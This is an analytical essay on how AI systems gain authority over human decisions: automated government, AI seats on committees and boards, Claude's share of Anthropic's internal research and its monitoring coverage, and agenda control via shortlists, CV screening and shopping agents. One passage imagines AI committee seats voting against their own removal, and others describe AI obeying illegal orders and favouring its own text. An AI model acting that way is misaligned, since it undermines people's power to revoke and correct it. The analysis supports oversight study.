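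One of their examples is the "Saturday Night Massacre" of October 1973. President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general refused and resigned, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line carried out the order. Neither man had a veto, since Nixon still got the dismissal. But their departures turned an internal instruction into a national scandal, and Nixon resigned the following August. A count of decisive coalitions would miss this kind of influence, because the two officials couldn't settle the outcome but still made it more politically damaging for Nixon.

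Automation can also make refusal less likely by reducing the number of people needed to carry out an order. Suppose an unlawful order needs the cooperation of 20 officials, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If automation cuts the number to three, the chance falls to about 27%. With no officials involved, only the software could refuse. Twenty copies of one AI system wouldn't restore the original odds, because identical copies are likely to respond to the same order in the same way. Real officials aren't independent either, since they may all fear the same superior, or one refusal may encourage others.

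Davidson and colleagues write about AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and they expect even that AI to replace people gradually. They make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power. They expect pressure to make AI systems follow the law, particularly in armed forces and government, so they don't think the systems would obey leaders unquestioningly by default. A leader might even welcome legal limits, because without them a successor would inherit equally obedient systems.

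The disagreement is therefore largely about whether software that takes over people's work can also refuse orders as people can. Davidson and colleagues describe one scenario in which a state under military pressure hurriedly replaces soldiers with robots. Their makers have trained them to follow both the law and the head of state, but haven't taught them which to put first when the two conflict, and in some situations the robots obey an illegal order. Davidson and colleagues also think AI systems would be easier to fool than people, because they would have less information about their surroundings. A soldier ordered to clear a parliament building can look out of the window or phone a friend, while a machine might have only the reports its commander supplied.

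One serious argument for automated government is that officials who are free to refuse an unlawful order are also free to lose a file, favour a cousin or take a bribe. According to Savage Minds, supporters say automation could reduce human error and political bias and make decisions faster and more consistent. Albania has appointed a virtual minister called Diella to tackle corruption, but this is weak evidence for their case so far, since the information technology specialist Besmir Semanaj described Diella as "just a chatbot, not an autonomous system".

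The argument does not depend on Diella, though. If ten officials judge 900 routine claims and get 6% wrong, they make 54 mistakes. Software that gets 4% wrong would make 36, so a claimant who knew only these error rates should prefer the software.

But those 36 mistakes may all have the same cause, such as a type of payslip that the software misreads. Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI decision-makers could sometimes do much worse than people even if they seem better on average. Someone whom one official has wrongly refused can try another, who may well decide differently, but applying again to the same software with the same payslip will probably produce the same answer. The Dutch case also shows that automation doesn't necessarily remove bias, and a prejudiced rule affects every family in the country rather than only those whose files reach a prejudiced official.

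An organisation can limit an official's power to grant favours without removing the power to stop a mistake. The benefits office could require a second signature for unusual payments, which would make a bribe less useful, and still let any official halt a batch of refusal letters. This would not end corruption, because an official could demand money for not halting something, but requiring a written reason for each halt would make that harder. The office would also still have someone who could stop a demand like the student's before it was sent.

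### Signs to look for

The number of cases per official is easy to obtain but easily misread. In the benefits office, ten officials each decided 100 claims a week at first, and the two who remained at the end each decided 50. The office could truthfully say it had halved its officials' caseload. But the total of 1,000 claims divided by the number of officials rose from 100 to 500. Both figures belong in the record, along with the minutes a person spends on each claim.

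The share of cases closed with no human involvement is a more direct measure. In the benefits office, it rose from zero, when software only prepared files, to 90% once the software closed routine claims. The office should calculate the share separately for approvals and refusals, because a person still decides every refusal if software may approve claims but must pass every possible refusal to an official. The office also needs to define involvement strictly, since someone who approves 200 recommendations with one click may not have judged any of them. It should record each change in the definition of a routine claim, because a wider definition can take people out of hundreds of decisions without any new software.

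Besides counting staff, the best way for an office to start finding out who can still refuse is to examine a decision that went wrong. It should establish who saw the decision before it took effect, and whether any of them could have stopped it without permission from the person who ordered it. The office should also be able to name someone who could halt tomorrow's payments or letters without waiting for the supplier, and should know when somebody last did so and what happened to them afterwards. Officials are much less likely to use their formal right to refuse if a predecessor lost her job for stopping a batch of letters.

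## AI systems as members of the deciding group

In the benefits office, people lost authority because claims stopped reaching them. AI enfranchisement, the second mechanism Moon and Boudreaux describe, adds AI systems to the deciding group, which can take power from people even if they still see every case and keep every vote. A system's title may not reflect its power, since an organisation can give software an impressive title but no power, or let it stop any project without ever calling it a member.

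### Four grades of membership

How much an AI system's place in a group matters depends on what happens when people disagree with its output. The foundation's committee could use a scoring program in four ways.

| Grade | At the foundation | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Title without power | The annual report lists the program as an honorary member | No record of any decision refers to its output |
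| Advice | Members read its scores and then vote as they like | Members have gone against the scores without needing anyone's permission |
| Vote or veto | Its score counts as a sixth vote, or no project below 60 points may receive money | With every person's vote held fixed, a different score would have changed a result |
| Sole power within set limits | It awards grants of up to £2,500 | Money has left the account without a person approving the award |

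A veto can give software more power than a vote. Suppose the software's score counts as a sixth vote alongside those of five members, and a grant needs four of the six. The software is pivotal when exactly three members say yes, which happens in 10 of the 32 ways they can vote. Any four members can still fund a project without it. If a grant instead requires a minimum score and three of the five members' votes, the software is pivotal whenever at least three members say yes, which happens in 16 of the 32 ways. Even all five members cannot fund a project that scores too low, though they can still refuse any project, whatever its score.

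Advice is the hardest grade to judge from outside, because the grade depends only on what members could do if they disagreed with the program. Members who are free to ignore its score may never do so, and the program may then have real authority that the rules don't give it.

### Two AI seats on a committee of five

Suppose two of the foundation's five members retire, AI systems take their seats, and the quota stays at three votes. There are still ten minimal coalitions. Six contain two people and one system, three contain one person and both systems, and one contains all three people. The people can therefore pass a grant that both systems oppose only if all three agree, while the systems need at least one person's vote to pass anything.

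If all five seats vote independently, each has a fifth of the rescaled Banzhaf power, as on the original committee. The two systems together hold 40%, the same as their share of the votes.

The result changes if both seats run the same model and always vote alike, because they then act as one member with two votes. The three people can vote in eight ways. The grant fails if all three say no and passes if all three say yes, whatever the systems do. In the other six cases, the systems decide the outcome. A person is pivotal only when the systems say yes and both colleagues say no, or the reverse, which is two of the eight ways the others can vote. The systems therefore have 6 of the 12 swings and each person has 2, so the systems hold 50% of the power with 40% of the votes. Each person's chance of being pivotal falls from 37.5% to 25%.

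When a five-member group includes two AI systems, the three people decide by majority only if the systems disagree, because the systems' votes then cancel out. When the systems agree, they need only one person's vote to win, while the other side needs all three. Systems that always vote alike therefore never leave the decision to a majority of the people. If one model held both seats and then took a third, it would have three of the five votes and decide everything.

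A foundation could easily end up with two copies of one model, since buying both systems from one supplier is simpler and probably cheaper. Copies of a model contain the same learned numbers, so they will usually give the same answer when they receive the same application and instructions. Many AI products add a little randomness to their output, so the copies might disagree on a close case. The foundation could also instruct one copy to give priority to the budget and the other to small villages. Neither the randomness nor the different instructions help if the model has a flaw like the misread payslips in the benefits office, because both copies share it.

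Copies can also share an attitude to risk. A group might have to choose between a clinic that is certain to treat 100 patients and a mobile unit with an even chance of treating 250 or none. The mobile unit would treat 125 on average, but a cautious member could reasonably prefer the clinic. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two ways to settle how cautious an AI system should be. It can be a proxy that reproduces its user's attitude, or an off-the-shelf tool whose attitude the developer sets or tightly limits. If two of the five members were off-the-shelf tools, the developer's degree of caution would influence every close vote. If they were proxies for the chair, the chair would in effect control three of the five votes.

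AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* describes a proposal that raises the same question on a much larger scale. Each citizen would have a personal AI trained on their needs and beliefs, and millions of these proxies would debate and vote on laws. People could still vote directly on the issues they cared about most. Nobody has built such a legislature. If it worked as intended, it would represent more views than any parliament does now. But if most of the proxies ran on a handful of models, a flaw in one model could shift millions of votes in the same direction at once.

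### A minister, a party leader and some company boards

Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, brought Diella into his cabinet in September 2025, with the announced task of managing public procurement, according to Dnews' *Αλβανία*. Diella had previously been the virtual assistant on e-Albania, the state's online services portal. Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim* gives government figures of 972,000 interactions by that September and 36,000 documents with Diella's digital seal. Stamping a birth certificate for someone who is entitled to one involves no choice, so the software would have sole power within limits only if it also judged who was entitled.

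Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down parts of two presidential decrees, which made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, Diella. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the court found that Diella is a platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, and that the decrees did not make it a member of the Council of Ministers. The court also found that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace powers that the law gives to officials. *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026) reports that the body or official holding the legal power is therefore liable for what the software does.

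ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* reports that the court ruled only that it had no jurisdiction on the grounds the opposition had chosen, and did not confirm that the appointment was constitutional. Two judges dissented and would have struck down the provisions, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

The court described Diella as an aid for processing procurement data more quickly, which would make it at most an adviser, despite its minister's title. But the ruling concerns formal authority, and an official who approves whatever ranking the platform produces is liable for a choice they did not really make. A tender in which the software excluded a bidder before any official had looked at the bid would be evidence for a higher grade.

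A small Japanese party, Path to Rebirth, announced in September 2025 that its next leader would be an AI. The party had just failed to win a seat in the upper house, and its founder, Shinji Ishimaru, had stepped down. Koki Okumura, a doctoral student who researches AI, won the contest to succeed him and became the formal head, so a person still signs for the party and is accountable for it. Okumura said the AI would not dictate members' political activities but would handle matters such as distributing resources among them. When he made the announcement, the party had not decided how or when this would start, so the AI began with a title but no power. It would have sole power, within limits, if the party paid out campaign money according to its output and no person could change the amounts first.

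AI systems on company boards have had different amounts of power. In 2024 International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi investment group, appointed an AI system called Aiden Insight as a non-voting board observer, which is an advisory role. In 2014 the Hong Kong venture capital firm Deep Knowledge Ventures announced that a program called VITAL was joining its board. VITAL was not legally a director, but the firm's managing partner, Dmitry Kaminskiy, later said that the board had agreed not to invest without the program's support. As long as the board kept to that agreement, VITAL had a veto over investments, which is more power than many human directors have.

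Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced in October 2025 that an AI system called SKAI would be a voting member of its board. The effect of its vote depends on the board's size, the number of votes needed to pass a motion, and how often members disagree. Suppose a board has eight people and one AI system, and a motion needs five votes to pass. The AI system decides the outcome when the people split four to four, which happens in 70 of the 256 ways they can vote, or 27%. Many boards reach consensus before they vote, and the AI system's vote then doesn't change the outcome. The minutes of a meeting where members disagreed would be the best evidence of how much its vote matters.

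Company law often prevents an AI system's vote on a company board from counting. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person. A board there can consult a program freely, but a resolution that passed only because of the program's vote would be open to challenge. The human directors sign the resolution and owe the duties that go with it, so shareholders would sue them rather than the software.

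### Software that votes shares and spends money

Asset managers vote on behalf of the people whose savings they invest, usually at far more company meetings than their staff can study. Many have long paid specialist firms called proxy advisers for recommendations. In January 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that JPMorgan's asset management arm would stop using proxy advisers for its American votes. An in-house AI platform, Proxy IQ, would instead analyse data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and make recommendations to portfolio managers.

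Formally, that makes Proxy IQ an adviser. But if each meeting had ten items and a manager spent five minutes on each, 3,000 meetings would take 2,500 hours, much of it in the few spring weeks when most companies hold their meetings. A firm that lacks those hours may cast votes as the software recommends unless somebody objects. The software alone would then determine the votes on items that nobody opened. To tell whether this was happening, an outsider would need to know how many votes went through without a portfolio manager opening the file. Either way, American investment advisers who vote their clients' shares must have written policies designed to serve the clients' best interest, and using software does not relieve them of that duty.

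A software agent that can place orders without a person's approval has sole power over those purchases, within limits. Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude, tried this on a small scale in 2025, when it let Claude run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock and set the prices, while people from a partner company, Andon Labs, filled the shelves. The shop lost money, partly because Claude sold some items for less than they had cost. The people involved could have stopped the experiment at any time, but they still paid for the stock Claude had chosen.

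When a software agent makes a purchase, a person or company generally bears the consequences. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, two software agents can form a contract even if no individual knew about it or reviewed its terms. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held a company responsible for what its chatbot said. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay.

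Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that AI agents could create "responsibility gaps", in which nobody can be held responsible for a harmful act, and they examine how users, developers and agents might share responsibility. The rules just described close part of that gap by treating the software's choice as the choice of the organisation that uses it, which makes the organisation liable. A company can therefore be legally responsible for a purchase that no one there chose, and its signature on the contract doesn't show whether a person or the software made the decision.

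### How much of its own development Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the estimate as one of three measures that would let the public follow what happens inside AI companies.

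In the index, "leads" means AL4 on a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that at AL4 it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, an AI system would have to identify a problem, work out what to do about it, then develop, test and deploy a solution with no person involved. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic said that Claude had not reached this level in any of the work it measured.

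To produce the ratings, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the most detailed level. One Claude model examined how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026).

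Errors in Claude's self-rating matter most at the boundary between AL3 and AL4. More than 90% of the work is rated AL3 or above, so at least 64% is at AL3, one step below "leads". If Claude rated one in ten of those AL3 tasks too strictly, the true share at AL4 would be about 32% rather than 26%. It would be lower than 26% if some of the tasks rated AL4 belonged at a lower level. Anthropic could test this by asking people to rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

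Like the GSA's count of hours saved, even an accurate index would measure work, not authority. At AL4, a person instructs and supervises Claude, so whether Claude is only an adviser or has a stronger role depends on how closely that person checks the result before anyone uses it.

On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, AI agents decide individual actions on their own within limits, and a separate piece of software checks every action first and can block it. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on the platform at any one time. The software blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000.

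A second system reviews activity afterwards, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and passes about 50 of the most serious to people. Business Today reports that the system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week. People see roughly one transcript in every one to two million this way. They also see agents' work when they supervise it directly, but the published figures don't show how much of it they read.

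METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It found that the company was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In response, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. This is consistent with Claude doing a growing share of the work while people still make the most important choices.

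Outsiders can check only part of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, although METR could share its main conclusions freely. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several organisations continuing access so that they can monitor measures such as the index.

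### Who may change the decider

AI research is unusual because it produces the next system that will make decisions. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (Tan, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of authority involved in this work. Occupancy is carrying out a decision, and revision authority is the right to change whoever or whatever carries it out. Tan's example is a learned program that repeatedly decides which data a computer should drop from its fast memory. The program cannot retrain itself or rewrite its own code, and people installed and maintain it.

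Tan writes about computer system design, but the distinction also applies to a committee. If the scoring program ranks this year's applications, it occupies the decision. It would have some revision authority if it could adjust the weight of each criterion by itself (which Tan calls self-tuning), more if it could rewrite its own scoring method (self-rewriting), and still more if it could redesign the selection process, for example by abolishing the interview (self-architecting). Tan would leave the system's purpose and the definition of a correct result to people. He also requires a check on every revision and a tested fallback.

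Decisions about how other decisions are made are rare and important, while the decisions they govern are frequent and individually trivial. A program could make 99.9% of a foundation's decisions while people made the few that determined the rest. Conversely, people might vote on every grant while software rewrote the criteria each year. A third party may also hold the authority to revise the system. If only the supplier can update the model, the committee can keep or drop the system but cannot correct it.

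Tan holds that occupancy without revision authority is not autonomy. A stronger objection is that a delegation people can revoke transfers no authority at all. On this view, power over small grants never left the committee, because the foundation only lent it to the program and can take it back at the next meeting. The Albanian court's reasoning gives this objection some support, since the court held that using a tool cannot transfer an official's powers.

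The objection is right about formal authority, but it confuses the power to replace a decision-maker with the power to make the decision. A football club's owners can dismiss the manager tomorrow, but the manager still picks tonight's team. The owners would have power over that choice only if they saw the team sheet before kick-off and could change it. Likewise, if the foundation's program pays out small grants immediately, the committee can change who decides next month's grants, but the program has already decided this month's.

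A committee's power to revoke authority also works differently on software than on people. A programme officer who could lose her job has a reason to work out what the committee wants, so the committee influences her even in months when it checks nothing. A fixed scoring program produces the same scores whether or not the members are considering removing it, so their power to remove it has no effect until they review what it has done and act.

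Removing AI members still requires enough votes. On the committee with three people and two AI seats that always vote alike, two people who want to abolish the AI seats will succeed if only people may vote on the question. If the AI seats may also vote and their output is "no", the third person can keep them in place, because removal takes three votes. A model could output "no" without any wish to survive, since one that rates proposals by how much work they save could easily give its own removal a low score. The AI seats are formally revocable under both rules, but they are much less likely to be revoked when they can vote on it, even before considering the work of finding and training new members.

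## AI systems choosing which options people see

People can keep every seat, vote and veto on a committee and still lose control of the outcome if software chooses what they vote on. Political scientists wrote about this kind of power, called agenda control, long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that researchers who study only open disputes miss a second kind of power, which keeps an issue from coming up at all. One of their examples is a professor who resolves to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting but then says nothing. The minutes would show no disagreement, so someone counting votes might conclude that everyone liked the policy.

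The professor knew what he had wanted to say, but the committee members may never learn that anyone proposed a new clinic if the foundation's software discards the application.

### Five ways to control an agenda

The simplest way to influence a decision is to leave options out, as the software does when it forwards only 20 of 200 applications. It could instead show the members all 200 in ranked order, but if they have time for only 20, they will read the first 20, and the effect will be the same as leaving out the other 180. The order of votes can also determine the result, as it did when the committee compared projects two at a time.

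The wording of the question matters too. A clinic in town will probably beat a village hall if the software asks members which project helps the most people per pound, but the village hall may win if it asks which place has the fewest facilities. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that authority often begins at this point, before any final decision, when a system turns need into a predicted cost or merit into a score. The argument is philosophical and not based on measurements, but the foundation's minimum of 60 points is a good example of it. Somebody had to decide what earns points, and a project whose benefits earn none is excluded before the members meet.

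The software could also put one proposal to the members, who must accept it or do nothing. Unlike persuasion, all five methods work without changing what people want.

### Striking out one project

When the foundation's original five members choose between a clinic, a library and a playground, each project loses a majority vote to one of the others. If the software passes on only two of the three, its choice of which project to leave out can therefore decide the result.

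| Project left out | Vote the members hold | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Library against playground | Library, by 4 to 1 |
| Library | Playground against clinic | Playground, by 3 to 2 |
| Playground | Clinic against library | Clinic, by 3 to 2 |

The software can produce any of the three results by removing one project, a different one for each result. The members' preferences, votes and coalitions are the same in every row, so the three measures Moon and Boudreaux propose don't change if we apply them only to the committee's vote. Moon and Boudreaux partly address this gap by recommending that researchers design separate benchmarks for when AI systems shape which alternatives reach people.

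Members can defend themselves better against a rigged order of votes than against an omitted option. If the first vote is between the clinic and the library and everyone votes sincerely, the playground eventually wins. But if the two members who rank the clinic first and the playground last foresee this, they can vote for the library in the first round, and it will go on to beat the playground. They can't do this if the software has removed the library, because the only vote is then between the clinic and the playground, with no later round to plan for.

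This method works only when the three projects beat each other in a circle. If the clinic would beat both other projects, the software can change the result only by removing the clinic. That omission is easier to notice, at least for people who have seen all the original proposals.

### How far a series of votes can lead

In *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting Models and Some Implications for Agenda Control* (1976), Richard McKelvey showed that the order of votes can affect the outcome much more when a decision has several parts, such as how much to spend in each of several places.

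For example, suppose the three remaining committee members come from different villages, and each votes honestly for whichever plan gives their own village more money. The current plan gives each village £30,000. A program working for the chair proposes £40,000 for the chair's village, £50,000 for the treasurer's and nothing for the secretary's. The chair and the treasurer vote for it. The program then proposes £89,000 for the chair's village, nothing for the treasurer's and £1,000 for the secretary's. The chair and the secretary vote for this plan because both their villages gain from it, so two majority votes have given the chair's village nearly all the money.

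McKelvey's theorem concerns voters who each have a favourite combination, say of health and school spending, and who prefer options closer to it. McKelvey proved that whoever picks the proposals can lead the group from any combination to any other through a series of votes, unless some combination can survive a vote against every other, which is rare. The final combination can even be one that every voter likes less than the starting one.

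The theorem assumes that the agenda setter knows everyone's preferences and that voters judge each proposal without anticipating later ones. A treasurer who had foreseen the second proposal would have voted against the first. Human chairs rarely know their colleagues' preferences precisely, and real meetings end before the thirtieth vote. Software with a record of every member's past votes could predict their preferences better than a chair can, which may make the first assumption more realistic, though not necessarily the second.

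### One proposal or nothing

Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed take-it-or-leave-it offers in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). In their model, one party makes a proposal that voters can only accept or reject, and if they reject it, a known fallback takes effect.

Suppose the foundation spent £20,000 on village halls last year and will spend the same again unless it decides otherwise. Its five members would ideally spend £30,000, £40,000, £50,000, £60,000 and £70,000, and each prefers whichever of any two amounts is closer to their own. If any member may suggest an amount, they should end up at £50,000, because a majority prefers it to any other.

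Now suppose that only the software may propose a figure, and that its supplier has set it to propose the highest spending the members will accept, up to £100,000. The member in the middle wants £50,000, so the fallback is £30,000 too low for her. She will therefore accept a higher figure if it is less than £30,000 too high, which means anything below £80,000. An offer of £79,000 passes by three votes to two, while an offer of £81,000 fails by the same margin. At £79,000, the committee spends less than the supplier's £100,000 limit but £29,000 more than it would have chosen for itself.

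The highest offer that can pass is twice the middle member's figure minus the fallback, so a worse fallback gives the proposer more power. If rejection meant no money for village halls, the software could get almost the full £100,000 approved. If rejection meant £40,000, it could get no more than about £60,000, and if rejection meant £50,000, it could get no more than that. Someone checking an AI system that makes single proposals should therefore ask what happens when people reject one, and who decided that. The members can also remove most of the software's advantage by allowing amendments. This all assumes that members compare the offer with the fallback, which people often fail to do when software makes the recommendation.

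### Shortlists of job applicants

Employers already use AI to decide which applicants a recruiter sees. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) describes the usual process, in which software extracts information from each CV, scores it against the job description, ranks the applicants and produces a shortlist. A recruiter then reviews the shortlist and makes the final decision. The European Union's AI Act classifies such screening as high-risk.

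Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now score some CVs. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four of them on 210 CVs for 14 jobs in India. They started with a CV that met all of a job's requirements, then removed up to three required qualifications or added up to three that the employer preferred but did not require, so they knew which CV in each pair should win.

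All four models chose the stronger CV more often when they received it second, by 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and by 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When those two models received the stronger CV first, they chose the weaker one more than half the time. Roy and colleagues then gave the models four CVs at once, in all 24 possible orders. The strongest CV was still the most likely choice, but the models chose it most often when it was last and less often the closer it was to the top.

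If a model favours the last file it reads and the office sorts applications from oldest to newest, late applicants get an unintended advantage. Part of the outcome then depends on the filing order, but no one has taken that authority from the recruiter, because no one is exercising it.

An employer can avoid comparisons by having the model score each CV separately. Roy and colleagues found that scores out of 100 reflected changes in qualifications better than yes-or-no decisions did. When they removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the CV every time when making a yes-or-no decision. However, the same score can mean different things in different models. The cut-off that best matched a model's own yes-or-no decisions was 53 for one model and 73 for two others, so an employer that kept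 a pass mark of 60 while changing models could shortlist a very different group of applicants.

Models can also prefer their own writing. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 CVs that people had written before AI writing tools were common. They had several models write a new opening summary for each CV without changing the facts, then asked each model to choose between its own summary and the person's. After adjusting for the quality of the writing, they found that the larger models had a bias of 67% to 82% towards their own summaries. The bias is the difference between how often a model chose its own summary and how often it chose the person's, so a model with a bias of 82% chose its own about 91 times in 100 and the person's 9 times. The researchers also compared three models with human judges, and these models tended to choose their own summaries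 even when the judges thought the person's was better.

Xu and colleagues simulated hiring in 24 occupations to test how a model's bias towards CVs it wrote would affect a shortlist. In each run, five candidates, each with one human-written and one AI-written CV, competed for four interviews. An unbiased model would pick two CVs of each kind on average. Candidates whose CVs came from the same model that judged them were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting. A recruiter who interviewed only the four finalists, however fairly, could not correct this bias.

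The bias can be partly corrected. Telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text cut the bias from 79% to 30% in LLaMA 3.3, but only from 82% to 61% in GPT-4o. Letting two much smaller models vote alongside the main one reduced it to 23–30% in the three models tested. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. The preference was also much weaker and less consistent when a model compared its own text with another model's, so applicants gain mainly from using any AI at all, and using the same model as the evaluator does not always help further.

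### What recruiters do with the shortlist

These experiments test models without a recruiter. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters in late 2025 about how they used AI at work. Most felt they alone made the hiring decisions. But many described using AI to write the job description, the interview questions and the marking scheme, and to summarise what candidates had said. The researchers call the AI an "invisible architect" of the decision.

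One recruiter said her screening tool saved her time by filtering applicants, and that she didn't have to double-check whom it removed. Another said she could "almost blindly" forward the 15% of applicants that an AI agent had approved. She still felt in control, because she was responsible and had told the agent what to do. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she was describing formal authority. She could have opened the other 85% of the files, but as long as she didn't, the agent had real authority over them.

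The study can't show how many good applicants these recruiters missed, because it relies on what a small group said about their own work. Surati and colleagues also sought out people who already used AI. The recruiters had a practical reason for filtering, since so many applicants were using AI to apply that it had become difficult to read every application. One recruiter wondered why salespeople were applying to be content editors. A filter that removes those applications gives her more time for the serious ones, and she would probably welcome that kind of agenda control.

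### Shopping agents and the order of offers

A person who asks an AI agent to find a good pair of headphones lets it choose which options they see, and perhaps which pair they buy. The agent chooses from a list that a shop has ranked. If the ranking influences the agent, the shop influences what the buyer sees, although the buyer may think the agent has compared everything.

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions at random and varied prices, ratings and reviews to separate the effect of position from product quality. All three models they tested favoured the top row. Among the columns, GPT-4.1 favoured the far left, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the middle two. Claude chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five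 times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. For Claude and GPT-4.1, moving a product up a row raised its chance of being chosen roughly as much as halving its price.

Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, and position still mattered when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain text list. When Google updated one of its models, it switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top. A buyer would have had no reason to notice, but sellers at the bottom of the page would have suddenly lost customers. The agents also sometimes chose from a narrow range of products, and never bought some brands of stapler.

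Order effects are easy to overlook in a test. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) point out in *A Cue's Hidden Price* that if testers show two products in each order equally often, an agent that always picks the first will choose each product half the time. It will look indifferent between them even though it isn't comparing them.

They also measured how far sellers can influence an agent by adding a sentence such as "Recommended by audio experts". They offered agents pairs of closely matched products, one with the added sentence, and raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. Across seven models and 113,472 trials, six kinds of wording each won at least 95% of choices when the prices were equal. But the price increase needed to cancel their effect ranged from 1.6% for the weakest wording to 21.4% for the strongest.

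Timing had an even stronger effect in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which agents received proposals from competing businesses. Every model tested strongly favoured the first proposal to arrive, and the selection rate for the second or third was often between 0% and 7%. According to *PriceBench* (2026), this made the advantage of responding quickly 10 to 30 times as great as the advantage of offering better quality. A plumber who replied in one second would beat a better plumber who replied in five, and the customer would hear only about the plumber who replied first.

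The direction of these effects varies. The CV screeners favoured the last file, most of the shopping results show a preference for the first or top option, and one update reversed a model's preference. To correct for order, an organisation therefore has to test the model it uses on its own kind of list, and test it again after an update, rather than apply a general rule.

### Summaries of public consultations

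A summary filters information the way a shortlist filters applicants. One recruiter whom Surati and colleagues interviewed puts AI summaries of job interviews in the candidate's file for the hiring manager. The file also contains the full transcripts, but he said people very rarely read them.

Governments do this on a larger scale when they ask the public for views. The British government has built a tool called Consult, which sorts responses into themes. It was first used live in 2025, on more than 2,000 responses the Scottish government received about regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The British government reported that the tool's results were nearly identical to those of officials.

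That is good evidence that the tool can find views many people share, but weaker evidence that it can find rare ones. Suppose 1,990 of 2,000 people call for stricter licensing, while ten nurses describe a complication that the draft rules would make more likely. A summary could describe 99.5% of the responses accurately and still leave out the ten that ought to change the rules. An official in a hurry might miss them too. But a minister who receives only the list of themes will believe she has heard from the public, and she will not be able to tell from the list that anything is missing.

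### When people narrow their own options

People may also stop considering an option that is still available to them. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this with 1,305 participants, using a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. In the main task, participants saw two boxes. Box A held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted they would take only box B, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. The contents were already fixed when participants chose, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only box B.

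In the first study, 41% of participants gave up the certain dollar when they believed an AI had made the prediction, compared with 26% when they believed a random wheel had filled the box. In a second, larger study, the figures were 42–45% and 15%. No AI had predicted anything, so the difference came from what people believed. In another study, participants played five rounds against a supposed AI. Some kept taking only one box, giving up the dollar, even when the AI had wrongly predicted each time that they would take both, and 31% still did so in the last round.

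Giving up the dollar can be reasonable. A person who treats their own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted can expect more from box B alone if the predictions are right more than two-thirds of the time. Participants on average estimated the accuracy at about 62%, slightly too low for that argument to work.

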